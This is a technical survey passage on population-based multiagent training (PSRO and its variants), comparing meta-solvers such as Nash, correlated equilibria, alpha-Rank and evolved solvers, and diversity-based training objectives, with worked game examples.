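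Wang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge every population by the least exploitable mixture it contains. A linear program can find this mixture in two-player zero-sum games small enough to write out. In general the search is harder, and each step may require computing a new best response. When the mixture is impractical to compute, they recommend applying the same solver to every population, regardless of which solver guided training, and choosing the solver that gives the lowest regret.

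In Leduc poker, the advantage of projected replicator dynamics over double oracle depended on the measure. The original comparison judged each method by its own solver, and projected replicator dynamics clearly outperformed double oracle. When both were judged by the equilibria of their tables, there was little difference. When both were judged by projected replicator dynamics, which found the less exploitable mixtures, they were about equal early on, and projected replicator dynamics later pulled ahead by a smaller margin than the original comparison suggested.

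The small table's equilibrium can be a poor basis for comparing methods, even when it is used for all of them. Wang and colleagues sampled five sets of five strategies from Kuhn poker. The equilibria of these small games had an average regret of 0.58 in the full game, summed over both players, while the best mixtures their search found averaged 0.32.

When exact best responses can't be computed, some researchers pool the policies from all the methods being compared and measure regret only against that pool. This gives a lower bound on full-game regret, but the bound can be tighter for one method than for another. In a test where Wang and colleagues could calculate full-game regret exactly, fictitious play had higher regret than the other methods in the full game but lower regret against the pool. They suggest that this happens when one method finds strategies that exploit those of the other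 methods, while the others find none that exploit its own.

### Games that unfold over time

PSRO mixes complete policies before the game starts, so it leaves out most of the ways to combine their decisions. If two policies differ in ten situations, their choices can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but the table contains only the original two.

McAleer and colleagues test how many policies PSRO adds in a small game. One player chooses which of two rounds of rock-paper-scissors to play, both players see the choice, and then both choose a move. The other player needs a move for each possible round, so it has nine deterministic policies. Three would be enough, since an even mixture of always rock, always paper and always scissors is an equilibrium strategy. But PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 trials, which started from random populations and used exact best responses.

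Extensive-form double oracle instead mixes actions at every decision. It solves a version of the game's extensive form, or decision tree, that includes only the actions used by the population's policies. Every round before the last must add a new action somewhere in the tree. A player with 3 actions in each of 30 situations has only 90 actions to add, compared with 206 trillion policies. One best response can also add actions in many situations at once. In a game where chance picks one of k copies of a simple matching game with n actions, the algorithm finishes in 2n rounds, regardless of k.

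The algorithm needed far fewer rounds than PSRO in Leduc poker, but each round takes more computation because it solves a tree instead of a table. If the equilibrium uses most of the actions, the smaller tree ends up as large as the full game. McAleer and colleagues expect the algorithm to help most in games with many actions where good play uses few of them. On a version of Leduc poker that includes a duplicate of every action, it reached lower exploitability than counterfactual regret minimization for the same amount of computation.

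The algorithm can need a lot of computation even if it finishes in few rounds. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that each time the algorithm solves the smaller tree to within its error threshold, it halves the threshold, and each halving roughly quadruples the work. In the worst case, the total work grows exponentially with the number of situations. A variant that looks for best responses at regular intervals, without waiting for a precise solution, produced much less exploitable strategies in a sequential version of Blotto.

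For games too large to write as a tree, McAleer and colleagues let the player choose a policy from the population at every decision and take that policy's action. This method beat PSRO and neural fictitious self-play on a Leduc poker game with 20 copies of each action, but by a smaller margin than in the exact experiments. Solving the smaller game now also required neural fictitious self-play, which used a large share of the practice games.

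Empirical game-theoretic analysis can also use a game tree. Konicki and colleagues recorded events during play to estimate payoffs more accurately, and they prove that the error bound shrinks by a factor of √c when c combinations of policies share the start of a path. They also ran PSRO with the tree in place of the table in three invented games. With the same number of simulations, the tree version's final regret was at least as low on average, and in the two larger games it got there in fewer rounds. The advantage was less clear in the smallest game because the ordinary version's results varied widely early on.

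But trees grow quickly. If each path passes through six decisions with three policies each, there are 729 paths, and with ten policies each there are a million. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, limit this growth by adding each new response at only a few selected points. Each branch in their tree stands for a trained policy that covers a whole stretch of play, so the tree can leave out most of what the players observe.

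The tree also offers a better training target. In a Nash equilibrium, a player can make a threat that it would never carry out, as long as nobody tests it. In one of the paper's test games, a negotiation, each player can walk away and take a private outside offer. An equilibrium could include a threat to walk away from a deal worth more than that offer, and a response trained against the threat would learn to give in. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every self-contained part of the tree, including parts that play never reaches. Konicki and colleagues found that PSRO approached equilibrium faster in the negotiation and in a general-sum version of Goofspiel when they trained new policies against subgame perfect equilibria instead of ordinary Nash equilibria.

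## Which solution concept suits the table?

The solution concept chosen for a payoff table affects which opponents the next policies train against, and it may also affect the mixture that the players finally use. In a two-player zero-sum table, Nash equilibrium is the obvious choice for the final mixture, though softer versions often make better training targets. With more players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and different equilibria can give the players very different payoffs.

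### Two-player zero-sum tables

Standard software finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum table by solving a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. If Aᵢⱼ is the row player's payoff when row policy i meets column policy j, the row player looks for the mixture p that solves

maximize v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1, and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

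Each column adds one constraint, so v is the payoff the mixture guarantees whatever the opponent plays. The column player solves the dual problem and gets the same number, the value of the game.

A zero-sum table can have many equilibria, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains why this does little harm. Any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the players don't need to agree on one in advance. Any mixture of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy. Researchers who want a single answer can therefore choose the unique equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly.

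### Copied policies

Training often produces policies that play almost alike, and copies distort simple averages. Suppose a population for rock-paper-scissors contains scissors twice:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors 1 | Scissors 2 | Average score | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Scissors 1** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
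| **Scissors 2** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Rock now has the best average only because it beats scissors twice. With a hundred copies of scissors, its average would be 0.97. The equilibrium still plays scissors a third of the time, splitting that third between the copies, and every policy earns 0 against it. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that adding copies never changes policies' scores against the maximum-entropy equilibrium of such a table. Training against an even mixture of the four policies, as fictitious play does, would add another rock to the population.

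They applied the idea to the scores of 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. In their meta-game, one side chooses a player and the other chooses a game that is hard for that player. A plain average put several programs ahead of the human, but at equilibrium the human tied with the best programs. The result depends on which games and programs are in the table. The researchers also warn that choosing tasks adversarially may make a poor training curriculum.

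The equilibrium's weights can also jump when the table changes slightly. Suppose policy A beats policy B by 1.5, B beats policy C by 1.5, and C beats A by 0.02. The equilibrium plays A and C almost half the time each. If A instead beats C by 0.02, the equilibrium always plays A. Simulation noise could easily cause this difference. Each mixture would lose very little if the other table were correct, but the oracle would train against quite different opponents.

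### When players can gain by coordinating

Outside two-player zero-sum games, nobody knows an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria in general. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, note that even approximate equilibria are intractable for some classes of two-player games. The equilibria are also no longer interchangeable. In the concert game from Wellman and colleagues, if one person follows the Bach equilibrium and the other the Stravinsky equilibrium, they go to different concerts and both get 0.

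The mixed equilibrium gives both people the same expected payoff, but it is only 1.2. The person who prefers Bach goes there with probability 3/5, so the other person expects 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 from Bach and 2/5 × 3 = 1.2 from Stravinsky, and is indifferent between them.

If they toss a coin that both can see and go together to the concert it selects, each gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the other person will be at the concert it selected. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends a policy to each player and no player gains by doing something else. If σ(a, b) is the probability that the signal recommends a to the first player and b to the second, and u is the first player's payoff, the condition for the first player is

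Σ_b σ(a, b) [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0 for every recommendation a and every alternative a′.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a correlated equilibrium, because each player must decide whether to follow the recommendation before hearing it. Suppose a referee in rock-paper-scissors recommends a different move to each player, with all six such pairs equally likely. A player who must commit in advance can't do better than follow the referee, because the opponent plays each move a third of the time. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play paper or scissors, and can switch to scissors and win 1/2 on average. The referee's rule is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

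Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The conditions for both correlated concepts are linear in σ for any number of players, so a linear program can find a solution, although the table grows exponentially with the number of players. The players need a shared signal and must agree beforehand on which equilibrium it will follow, so correlation doesn't remove the problem of choosing one.

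### Choosing one equilibrium

Choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy works well in two-player zero-sum games, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the game of Chicken to show that it can fail elsewhere. Two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if neither does, they crash and each loses 12. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which each swerves with probability 11/12. The third has an entropy of 0.83 bits and the others have 0, so this rule selects the third.

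Suppose each driver has two copies of the policy that goes straight. A driver who always goes straight can choose evenly between the copies, which adds one bit of entropy to the first two equilibria. The entropy of the third rises only to 0.994 bits because its drivers rarely go straight. Maximum entropy now selects an equilibrium in which one driver always gives way, although the game hasn't changed.

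In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues proposed choosing the correlated equilibrium σ that maximizes the Gini impurity, 1 − Σσ², which is the chance that two independent draws from σ differ. Like entropy, Gini impurity is highest for an even distribution, but maximizing it is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The solution always exists, is unique, and doesn't change if one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant. The same scaling can change which equilibrium has the highest total payoff. In the concert game, any mixture of the two shared concerts has a total payoff of 5, but if the first person's payoffs are doubled, always going to Bach gives the highest total.

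The Gini rule can still produce a poor outcome. Solving its quadratic program for the concert game gives the second row below:

| Solution | Both at Bach | Each at own favorite | Each at the other's favorite | Both at Stravinsky | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 1.2 |
| Maximum Gini correlated equilibrium | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.279 | 1.4 |
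| Shared coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The rule spreads weight as evenly as the conditions allow, so the two people still miss each other 44 per cent of the time. Marris and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which requires following the signal to beat every alternative by the largest possible margin. In the concert game, this version selects the shared coin.

Copies of a policy can change the Gini rule's solution too. If the first person has two copies of the Stravinsky policy, the chance that both people go to Stravinsky rises from 28 to 38 per cent. Researchers can merge exact copies before solving the table, but it is harder to recognize two separately trained networks that play almost alike.

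### Joint PSRO

Ordinary PSRO keeps a separate meta-strategy for each player. Joint PSRO, which Marris and colleagues introduced, keeps a single distribution over combinations of policies, and its oracle depends on the equilibrium it seeks:

1. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one new policy against the distribution of the other players' policies.
2. For a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a new policy for every recommendation it might receive, against the distribution of opponents that goes with that recommendation.

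In the rock-paper-scissors example with the referee, the coarse version would find no improvement, while training under the other version would produce a policy that plays scissors when told to play rock. The second version is stronger but needs many more training runs.

Marris and colleagues prove that each version reaches an equilibrium of its kind in the full game if the oracle and payoffs are exact. As with double oracle, any response that improves a player's payoff must be a new policy, so in a finite game the loop eventually stops finding improvements, though this can take exponentially long.

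The proof doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. If both populations in the concert game contain only the policy of going to Bach, each person's best response is also Bach, so the loop stops with payoffs of 3 and 2. The solver can't select the coin because Stravinsky isn't in the table. If each person instead starts with their own favorite, each learns the other's, the table is complete, and the result depends on the selection rule.

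The experiments used exact best responses on small games and ran for up to six hours each. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, two players share a payoff and must find a compatible trade among many. All solvers that used exact coarse correlated equilibria reached the best possible total payoff, while the usual PSRO solvers did not. In Sheriff, where a smuggler can bribe an inspector, joint PSRO also reached the best possible total payoff.

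The results also suggest a trade-off between payoff and exploration in choosing among equilibria. A rule that picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff can leave the loop stuck unless it breaks ties at random, and picking equilibria at random explores more. The maximum Gini rule was consistently good across the games even though its payoff is low in the concert game, so a mixture with a low payoff can still be a useful opponent.

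### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem with Nash equilibrium. Players who learn step by step often never reach one. They may circle forever, as self-play does in the disc game, or behave chaotically, so α-Rank measures where such players spend their time.

It begins with the response graph, in which each node is a profile and an arrow leads from one profile to a second if a single player can earn more by switching policies to reach the second. In the concert game, arrows lead from each profile in which the two people miss each other to both profiles in which they meet, and no arrows leave those two. In a symmetric two-player game the graph can be simpler, with one node per policy and an arrow from each policy to those that beat it.

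A random walk along the arrows ends in a sink component, a set of nodes that the walk can't leave and within which it can get from any node to any other. The concert game has two sinks, one for each concert. In rock-paper-scissors, the whole cycle is one sink. If a game has several sinks, the one the walk ends in can depend on where it starts, so α-Rank also allows occasional steps against the arrows.

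The probability of each step comes from a model of evolution. Every player is represented by a population of m individuals that all use the same policy. Once in a while, one individual tries another policy, and individuals then copy one another, usually preferring the policy that earns more. The newcomer's policy takes over the whole population with probability

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

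where Δ is the newcomer's payoff minus the payoff of the policy it would replace, and α sets how strongly individuals prefer higher payoffs. If Δ is 0, the probability is 1/m. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a policy that earns 2 more takes over 18 per cent of the time, an equally good one 2 per cent of the time, and one that earns 2 less about once in 100,000 attempts.

At each step, the walk picks one of the possible single-player changes at random and makes it with probability ρ. It can reach every profile from every other, so the long-run share of time it spends at each profile is unique. These shares are the α-Rank distribution.

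In the concert game, with the same m and α, the walk spends almost exactly half its time with both players at Bach and half with both at Stravinsky. If the players use this as a joint distribution, it is the same as the shared coin, and each gets an average of 2.5. If they instead choose concerts independently, each with equal probability, they meet only half the time and get an average of 1.25 each.

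Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a large α, which puts nearly all the weight on sinks. According to *α-Rank-Collections* (2022), researchers in practice look for the largest α at which the computer can still represent the probabilities of backward steps. Rowland and colleagues describe an alternative that sets α to infinity and adds a small fixed chance of moving against each arrow.

When α is very large, α-Rank ignores margins. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock by 10 and the other winning margins are 1. The walk still moves around the cycle as it does in the standard game, so α-Rank gives each move a third. The Nash equilibrium puts 5/6 of its weight on scissors and 1/12 on each of the other moves. Muller and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player zero-sum games at least one Nash equilibrium uses only policies that α-Rank gives weight to, but the two can weight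 those policies very differently.

Copies of a policy also distort α-Rank. With two copies of scissors, the walk leaves paper twice as fast because it has two ways to do so. In the limit of large α, it spends 40 per cent of its time at rock, 20 per cent at paper and 20 per cent at each copy of scissors, instead of a third at each move. As with average scores, copies raise the score of the policy that beats them and lower the score of the policy that loses to them.

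Computing α-Rank requires solving a linear system, which takes time cubic in the number of profiles. This is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, but the number of profiles can still make it impractical. Five players with 30 policies each have over 24 million profiles.

### Training against α-Rank

Muller and colleagues used α-Rank as a solver in PSRO and found that ordinary best responses can miss the policy that matters. Their example is a symmetric zero-sum game with five strategies, here called A to E and given specific payoffs:

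| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **E** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

E beats everything, so both Nash equilibrium and α-Rank put all their weight on it in the full game. Suppose the population starts with only C. The best response is D, which beats C, so α-Rank puts all its weight on D. The best response to D is A, which beats both, and the best response to A is B. With A, B, C and D in the population, C beats B and completes a cycle, and α-Rank spreads its weight over all four, with 30, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. Muller and colleagues give the weights as 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which don't solve the Markov chain for this graph, but either set leads to the same next step:

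| Strategy | Payoff against the α-Rank mixture | Share of the mixture it beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.8 | 30% |
| B | −16.9 | 40% |
| C | 38.7 | 40% |
| D | −1.4 | 20% |
| E | 0.1 | 100% |

The best response to the α-Rank mixture is C because it beats B by a huge margin. C is already in the population, so the loop stops without finding E. Double oracle would find E, because E earns 0.1 against the table's equilibrium and no policy in the table earns more than 0. An α-Rank mixture, by contrast, can be exploited by a policy already in the table.

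Muller and colleagues therefore changed the oracle. Their preference-based best response maximizes the weight of the opponents it beats, regardless of the margin:

maximize over s: Σᵢ πᵢ · 1[s beats sᵢ],

where πᵢ is the α-Rank weight of policy sᵢ, and the bracket counts 1 if s beats sᵢ and 0 otherwise. In the example, this selects E. In games with separate populations, the oracle produces a new policy for each player and each sink of the table's response graph.

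With this oracle, PSRO on symmetric two-player games always ends with a population that contains at least a cycle from the full game's only sink. In general games it may still get trapped. If the oracle may return only policies that are not already in the population and that beat something, the final population always contains at least one complete sink. Ordinary reinforcement learning can serve as the oracle in symmetric two-player games that end only in a win or a loss, because maximizing the average payoff then also maximizes the chance of winning. Training such an oracle is harder in games where the margin of victory varies.

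In tests on random games with four and five players and up to 30 strategies each, the preference-based oracle recovered more of the sinks than ordinary best responses. Muller and colleagues also tested α-Rank on poker, using ordinary best responses, and it did surprisingly well for a method that doesn't aim at Nash equilibrium. In two-player Kuhn poker, it reduced exploitability about as fast as exact Nash equilibrium. In three-player Leduc poker, where they couldn't compute exact Nash equilibria, it reduced exploitability faster than both an even mixture and projected replicator dynamics.

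Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, solve the mismatch by changing the graph instead of the oracle. They draw an arrow only when a player switches to a best response, since reinforcement learning is meant to find the best reply and not just a better one. They score each profile by whether it belongs to a sink of this graph.

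### Other solvers designed by hand

The even mixture of fictitious play is the simplest solver, but it counts every copy and every early mistake.

Quantal response equilibrium models players who choose better policies more often, but not always. In the most common form, the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the policy's payoff and λ measures how carefully the players choose. In the earlier game with rock, paper and X, paper earns 1 more than rock against any opponent in the table. With λ = 0.6, players therefore choose rock 35 per cent of the time, and the best response to that mixture is X.

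The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' payoffs. In the concert game, using a shared coin gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 and always going to the same concert gives 3 × 2 = 6, so the solution favors the coin if the players can share one. The solution suits negotiations, where an agreement that gives most of the total to one side is a poor one.

### Solvers found automatically

Researchers can also train a solver instead of choosing an existing one. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, Feng and others did this in 2021 with neural auto-curricula, in which a neural network takes the payoff table as input and outputs the meta-strategy. They ran PSRO with this network on games drawn from a chosen family, measured the regret of the final meta-strategy, and adjusted the network to reduce that regret. The trained network was an effective solver for that family.

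The AlphaEvolve search by Li and colleagues produced readable code instead of a network. The search used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored each new version by its exploitability after 100 rounds of PSRO. Both the training solver and the evaluation solver started as even mixtures. The training solver that it found repeats these steps at least 1,000 times per round, and more as the population grows:

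1. Calculate each policy's payoff against the opponents' current mixture, and subtract the average over the population.
2. Add half of the change since the previous step, to anticipate where the payoffs are heading, and a small bonus for policies with little weight.
3. Add the result to a running total for each policy, and reset negative totals to zero.
4. Weight the policies in proportion to their totals, then shift some weight toward the policies that currently earn the most.

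The shift in step 4 starts at 30 per cent of the mixture and falls to 5 per cent by round 75. The solver returns the average of its mixtures over all steps. The evaluation solver is similar, but it runs for at least 8,000 steps, shifts only 1 per cent of the weight, and returns the last mixture.

Li and colleagues then removed or swapped parts of the program and compared exploitability on the 14 games that the search had not used. Using the evaluation solver for training typically made exploitability about 3.5 times as high, while using the training solver for evaluation lowered it by about 5 per cent. Replacing the running totals entirely with the softened choice of the current best policies made it about 19 times as high. Their simplified solver did about 13 per cent better than the evolved one.

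Li and colleagues also tested both solvers on random games with three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies each, using 1,000 games for each combination. Both beat an even mixture, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching in every setting. The older methods typically stopped improving before halfway through the run. These games are constant-sum, so they don't test coordination. Li and colleagues have no proof that either solver converges.

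### What the new policy tries to maximize

A solver chooses the opponents, but the oracle also needs an objective, which Bighashdel and colleagues call the response objective. In ordinary PSRO, this is the new policy's own payoff. Alternatives include the players' total payoff and the objective used in the preference-based oracle. In 2024, Wang and Wellman tested many combinations of solvers and objectives. Bighashdel and colleagues report that Wang and Wellman found the objective was pivotal in steering the search toward goals such as higher total payoff, and that choosing the solver carefully improved the results further.

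A small example shows why the solver alone may not be enough. Two people can each work alone or contribute to a joint project. If both work alone, each gets 1. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 0 and the other gets 3. If both contribute, each gets 4. Suppose each population contains only the policy of working alone. Every solver then returns that policy, because it is the only one available. A policy trained for its own payoff also works alone, since 1 is more than 0, and the loop stops. A policy trained for the total payoff contributes, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. The new table has one equilibrium in which both contribute and another in which both work alone, so the solver now has to choose between them.

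## Does training for diversity help?

PSRO rewards a new policy only for beating the current mixture of opponents, not for differing from existing policies. Training may therefore return a policy close to one already in the population, and Perez Nieves and colleagues think this is why several versions of PSRO stall. Even with a perfect oracle, PSRO stops in the disc game once it has three well-placed policies.

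Many researchers have therefore added a reward for diversity to the training objective. They hope that a more varied population will contain an equilibrium of the full game sooner, or that it will win by larger margins against opponents who play badly. A method can achieve one of these goals without the other. In the disc game, for example, any policies added after those three help only against weak opponents.

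### Rectified Nash response

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covers all the useful styles in a game, not just one mixture that can't lose. Their rectified Nash response repeats these steps:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the table.
2. For each policy that the equilibrium uses, keep only the equilibrium policies that it beats or ties, in their equilibrium proportions.
3. Train a new policy against that mixture, starting from the old policy, and add it to the population.

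The idea is that policies should "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". The disc game shows why ignoring weaknesses can help. Take three policies halfway between the center and the edge: (0.5, 0), (−0.25, 0.43) and (−0.25, −0.43). The policy (0.5, 0) beats (−0.25, 0.43). If training moves it a distance of 0.5 in the direction that most improves that result, it ends up at (0.93, 0.25), close to the edge. If it instead trains for the same distance against (−0.25, −0.43), which beats it, it ends up at (0.07, 0.25), closer to the center than before. In this example, training on strengths therefore enlarges the gamescape, while training on weaknesses shrinks it.

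The same paper measures a population's effective diversity as

d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0),

where p is the table's equilibrium and φ(i, j) is policy i's payoff against policy j. It is the average amount by which the equilibrium's policies beat one another, with losses counted as zero. For rock-paper-scissors, it is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. In the disc game, it is 0.29 for a triangle of policies on the edge and 0.07 for one at half the radius, although both can guarantee a tie. If one policy beats all the others, it is 0.

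Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games with many cycles. In Blotto, each player divided 10 coins among three areas in one of 66 possible ways, and whoever won more areas won the game. In differentiable Lotto, nine customers stood at random points in a square, and each player placed servers and divided one unit of weight among them. The payoff depended on how close the servers were to the customers, and training could follow its gradient directly.

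With the same number of calls to the oracle, rectified Nash response beat self-play, PSRO with Nash equilibrium and PSRO with an even mixture in both Blotto and Lotto. It was also the only method whose gamescape grew in every round of Lotto. The comparison counted training but not the simulations needed to fill the table. This probably matters little among the population methods, since each call to the oracle adds one policy under every method. Self-play needs no table, though, and it did better when the researchers kept all its past policies as a population. That version was still the worst in Lotto, but it slightly beat both ordinary versions of PSRO in Blotto.

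Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a case in which every policy has a weakness that only a specialized opponent can exploit, so the method keeps adding specialists whose skills are useless against any other opponent.

### A strategy that the method misses

In a game with rock, paper, scissors and a fourth move, X, that beats the other three, rectified Nash response never finds X. Perez Nieves and colleagues take this example from McAleer and colleagues. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors, as ordinary PSRO does. The equilibrium is then an even mixture of the three, and each trains only against the moves it beats or ties.

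Rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Against that mixture, rock earns 1/2, X earns 2/5, paper earns 0 and scissors earns −1/2, so the best response is rock. Training paper and scissors likewise returns the same moves, and the loop stops with an exploitability of 2/5. Ordinary PSRO finds X at this point because it trains against all three moves.

The failure depends on how one reads the method. The formula printed with the algorithm could also mean that the new policy faces all three opponents and only its wins count. Under that reading, X would score 2/5 and every other move 1/3, so the loop would find X.

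Other evidence counts against training only on strengths. Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's developers found it more important to fix weaknesses than to build on strengths. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary PSRO won 61 per cent of its games against rectified Nash response in eight-card Goofspiel.

### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues measure how many different policies a population contains, giving less credit to similar ones. Their measure uses a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that rarely contain similar items.

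If M is the payoff table, the similarity between two policies is the inner product of their rows, so the table of similarities is L = MMᵀ. The process draws each subset of policies with a probability proportional to the determinant of that subset's part of L. The population's diversity is the expected size of the subset:

Diversity = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹).

In a population of rock and paper, the payoff rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). They have length 1 and are at right angles, so L is the identity matrix. The four subsets are the empty one, rock alone, paper alone and both. Each has a determinant of 1, so each is equally likely, and the expected size is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.

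With scissors added, L has 2 on its diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The determinants are 1 for the empty subset, 2 for each single move, 3 for each pair and 0 for all three together. The set of all three has zero probability because the rows add up to zero, so each row can be computed from the other two. The expected size is (3 × 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 × 2)/16 = 1.5.

Adding X raises the diversity to 2.15, while adding a second copy of rock raises it only to 1.67. A learner that seeks diversity would therefore choose X. But the copy still raises the diversity, although it leaves the gamescape unchanged. The measure also depends on the payoff units. If every win in rock-paper-scissors were worth 10 instead of 1, the diversity would rise from 1.5 to 1.99.

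The new policy maximizes its payoff against the opponents' mixture plus τ times the diversity of the enlarged population, where τ is a weight the researchers choose. They prove that such a policy strictly enlarges the gamescape.

The method was tested on 28 payoff tables that Czarnecki and colleagues had collected, including the one with 888 AlphaStar players. On that table it had the lowest exploitability of all the methods and used fewer than 50 players. It came close to zero exploitability in almost all 28 games, while several other methods stopped improving. It also had lower exploitability than PSRO and rectified Nash response in Blotto with three areas and 10 coins.

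These results compare methods after the same number of rounds, but the time needed to calculate the measure grows with the cube of the population's size. The oracle trained no neural networks in the 28 games, since it only had to choose mixtures of rows in a finished table. X is also weak evidence for the method, since the researchers note that ordinary PSRO finds it.

### Behavioral and response diversity

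Two policies can behave very differently and still get the same results, or differ in one decision that changes the result of the game. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) therefore reward a new policy separately for behaving differently and for getting different results.

Behavioral diversity measures how much the new policy changes which situations arise and which actions the players take in them. Calculating this exactly is impractical in a large game, so Liu and colleagues estimate it with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to match its outputs only on situations and actions that occur under the current equilibrium. The new policy gets a bonus for reaching situations where the match is poor, because these are probably unfamiliar.

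Response diversity measures how far the new policy's results are from the gamescape. If A is the table with one row per existing policy, and a lists the new policy's results against the opponents, it is

min over β of ‖Aᵀβ − a‖²,

where β is a mixture of existing policies. Suppose both populations contain rock and paper. Rock's results are (0, −1) and paper's are (1, 0). Scissors, with results of (−1, 1), is at a squared distance of 4.5 from the nearest mixture of the two. X, with results of (0.4, 0.4), is at a distance of only 0.5, and a copy of rock or paper is at 0.

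A policy can also earn this reward by losing. One that forfeits every game gets (−1, −1), at a squared distance of 1, twice that of X. Liu and colleagues found that response diversity could push a poorly initialized policy toward worse results, so they train first for payoff and behavioral diversity, then for response diversity.

Their largest test was Google Research Football, a simulated soccer game with 11 players on each side and 3,000 steps per match. They trained every method for 300,000 steps. The method that rewarded both behavioral and response diversity won 74 per cent of its matches against self-play, 78 per cent against PSRO, 80 per cent against rectified Nash response, 69 per cent against the version with only behavioral diversity and 57 per cent against the version with only response diversity. The paper's text gives an average win rate of 60 per cent, which is lower than these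 figures imply. They left out expected cardinality, which depends on evolutionary search and didn't scale to this game.

Each method also played the game's built-in teams, and the version with both rewards had the best goal difference. These results show which trained policies played better soccer, but not which was closest to equilibrium, because nobody can calculate a reliable best response in a game this large.

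### Does a larger gamescape mean a better population?

Yao and colleagues argue that a larger gamescape is the wrong objective to reward. A gamescape records results against the opponent's current population, while exploitability depends on every possible opponent. They prove that a population with a larger gamescape can be more exploitable than one with a smaller gamescape.

In their example, the second player has the three usual moves, and the first player has those plus a strong version of each. A strong move beats the ordinary move of the same kind instead of tying with it. The first player's population contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The second player's contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The table shows the first player's payoffs in the full game, including those of two candidates for the next policy:

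| First player's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Before adding either candidate, the first player can guarantee 0.2 per round by playing scissors and strong rock 40 per cent of the time each and strong paper the other 20 per cent. Adding strong scissors raises the guarantee to 1/3, which the first player gets by mixing the strong moves evenly. But strong scissors adds nothing to the gamescape, because it differs from scissors only when the opponent plays scissors, and no policy in the second player's population does. Adding the mixture of rock and strong rock enlarges the gamescape but leaves the guarantee at 0.2.

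A method could avoid the mistake in this example by first adding scissors to the second player's population. But in a large game, researchers don't know which opponents are missing.

### Enlarging the policy hull

Yao and colleagues instead reward the new policy for its distance from the policy hull. The hull depends only on how the policies behave, not on which opponents they have faced. Enlarging the hull can never make the population more exploitable.

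Their method, policy space diversity, trains the new policy π to maximize

u(π, σ) + λ · min over π′ in the hull of dist(π, π′),

where σ is the opponent's meta-strategy, u is the payoff and λ is a weight. The distance is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the situations that π reaches. Finding the nearest policy in the hull is itself an optimization problem, so the researchers draw some mixtures at random and use the nearest of those.

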